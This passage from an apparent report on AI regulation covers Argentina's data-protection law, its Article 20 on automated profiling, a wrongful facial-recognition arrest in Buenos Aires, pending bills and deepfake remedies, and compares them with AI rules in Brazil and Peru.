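Argentina's data protection law, Law 25.326, is binding and was passed in 2000, long before the current systems existed. It generally requires consent for using personal data, limits their use to the purpose they were collected for, and lets people see and correct their records. Health data get extra protection, though hospitals may process their patients' data under professional secrecy. Lawyers now apply the law to newer practices. Moyano, in *Es válida la utilización de reconocimiento*, discusses it in connection with employers' use of facial recognition to check working hours.

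Article 20 of the law is similar to Riccillo's rule. A court ruling or administrative act that judges a person's conduct is void if it rests solely on a computer-generated profile of that person. But the article only covers courts and public authorities, so a private bank could still refuse a loan based on a score. It also doesn't fit the hospital case well, since a diagnosis of pneumonia isn't a judgement of conduct.

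Human review doesn't help much if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. In 2019 the facial-recognition system in the city of Buenos Aires led police to arrest Guillermo Ibarrola for a robbery he hadn't committed, and he spent six days in detention. The authorities had entered his identity number instead of the number of another man with the same name. An officer who compared his face with the photograph would have confirmed the match, because the mistake was in the record.

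City courts later halted the system and declared its use unconstitutional because it lacked the required safeguards. *Reconocimiento facial* (2026), a press report on research by the digital-rights network Al Sur, describes new or expanding projects of a similar kind in Santa Fe, Salta, Mendoza and Quilmes. Specialists told the newspaper they worried about unclear legal frameworks, opaque contracts and privacy. A bill introduced in the Cámara de Diputados (2025), the lower house of Congress, would require official authorisation and an assessment of the effects on human rights and data protection before anyone installs such a system. It would make the organisation that installs the system responsible for ensuring that it works properly, which is closer to Green's proposal than to a rule about individual police officers.

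Milei's government has shown more interest in using AI than in restricting it. In July 2024 its security ministry created a unit to use AI in policing. The unit's tasks include monitoring social media, analysing camera footage with facial recognition and predicting crimes. Around June 2026, a headline on Diario Río Negro's *Inteligencia Artificial* page reported that Milei had strongly defended companies and politicians run by AI, and quoted the phrase "it's not Terminator's Judgment Day". If "run by" means that the AI makes the final decisions, Milei's position is the opposite of what Riccillo recommends.

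People have some legal remedy even without an AI law. The lawyer Marcelo García Sellart told El Cronista that a court will apply existing law if no special law exists. For sexual deepfakes, a 2023 law known as the Ley Olimpia already treats sharing "real or edited" intimate material of a woman without her consent as a form of digital violence.

For other harm, a victim can sue under the civil code. In *Daños derivados de la inteligencia artificial generativa*, Forastiero (2024) asks whether making deepfakes counts as a "risky activity" and whether one rule should cover all uses of AI. Argentine law makes people liable for harm from risky activities even if they weren't careless. A victim would still have to find the person who made the deepfake, or persuade a court that someone else, such as the company behind the generator, should pay.

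### Brazil and Peru

Other Latin American countries have moved closer to the European model. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses of AI, set duties for high-risk systems, and let people contest automated decisions and ask for human review. The bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies in early 2026. Peru's AI law, Law 31814, dates from July 2023 but mostly states principles and promotes the technology. Detailed rules followed in September 2025 and began to apply in January 2026, with deadlines that vary by sector. They prohibit some uses and require human oversight of high-risk ones, so Peru has gone further than Argentina in making a principle like Riccillo's a legal duty.
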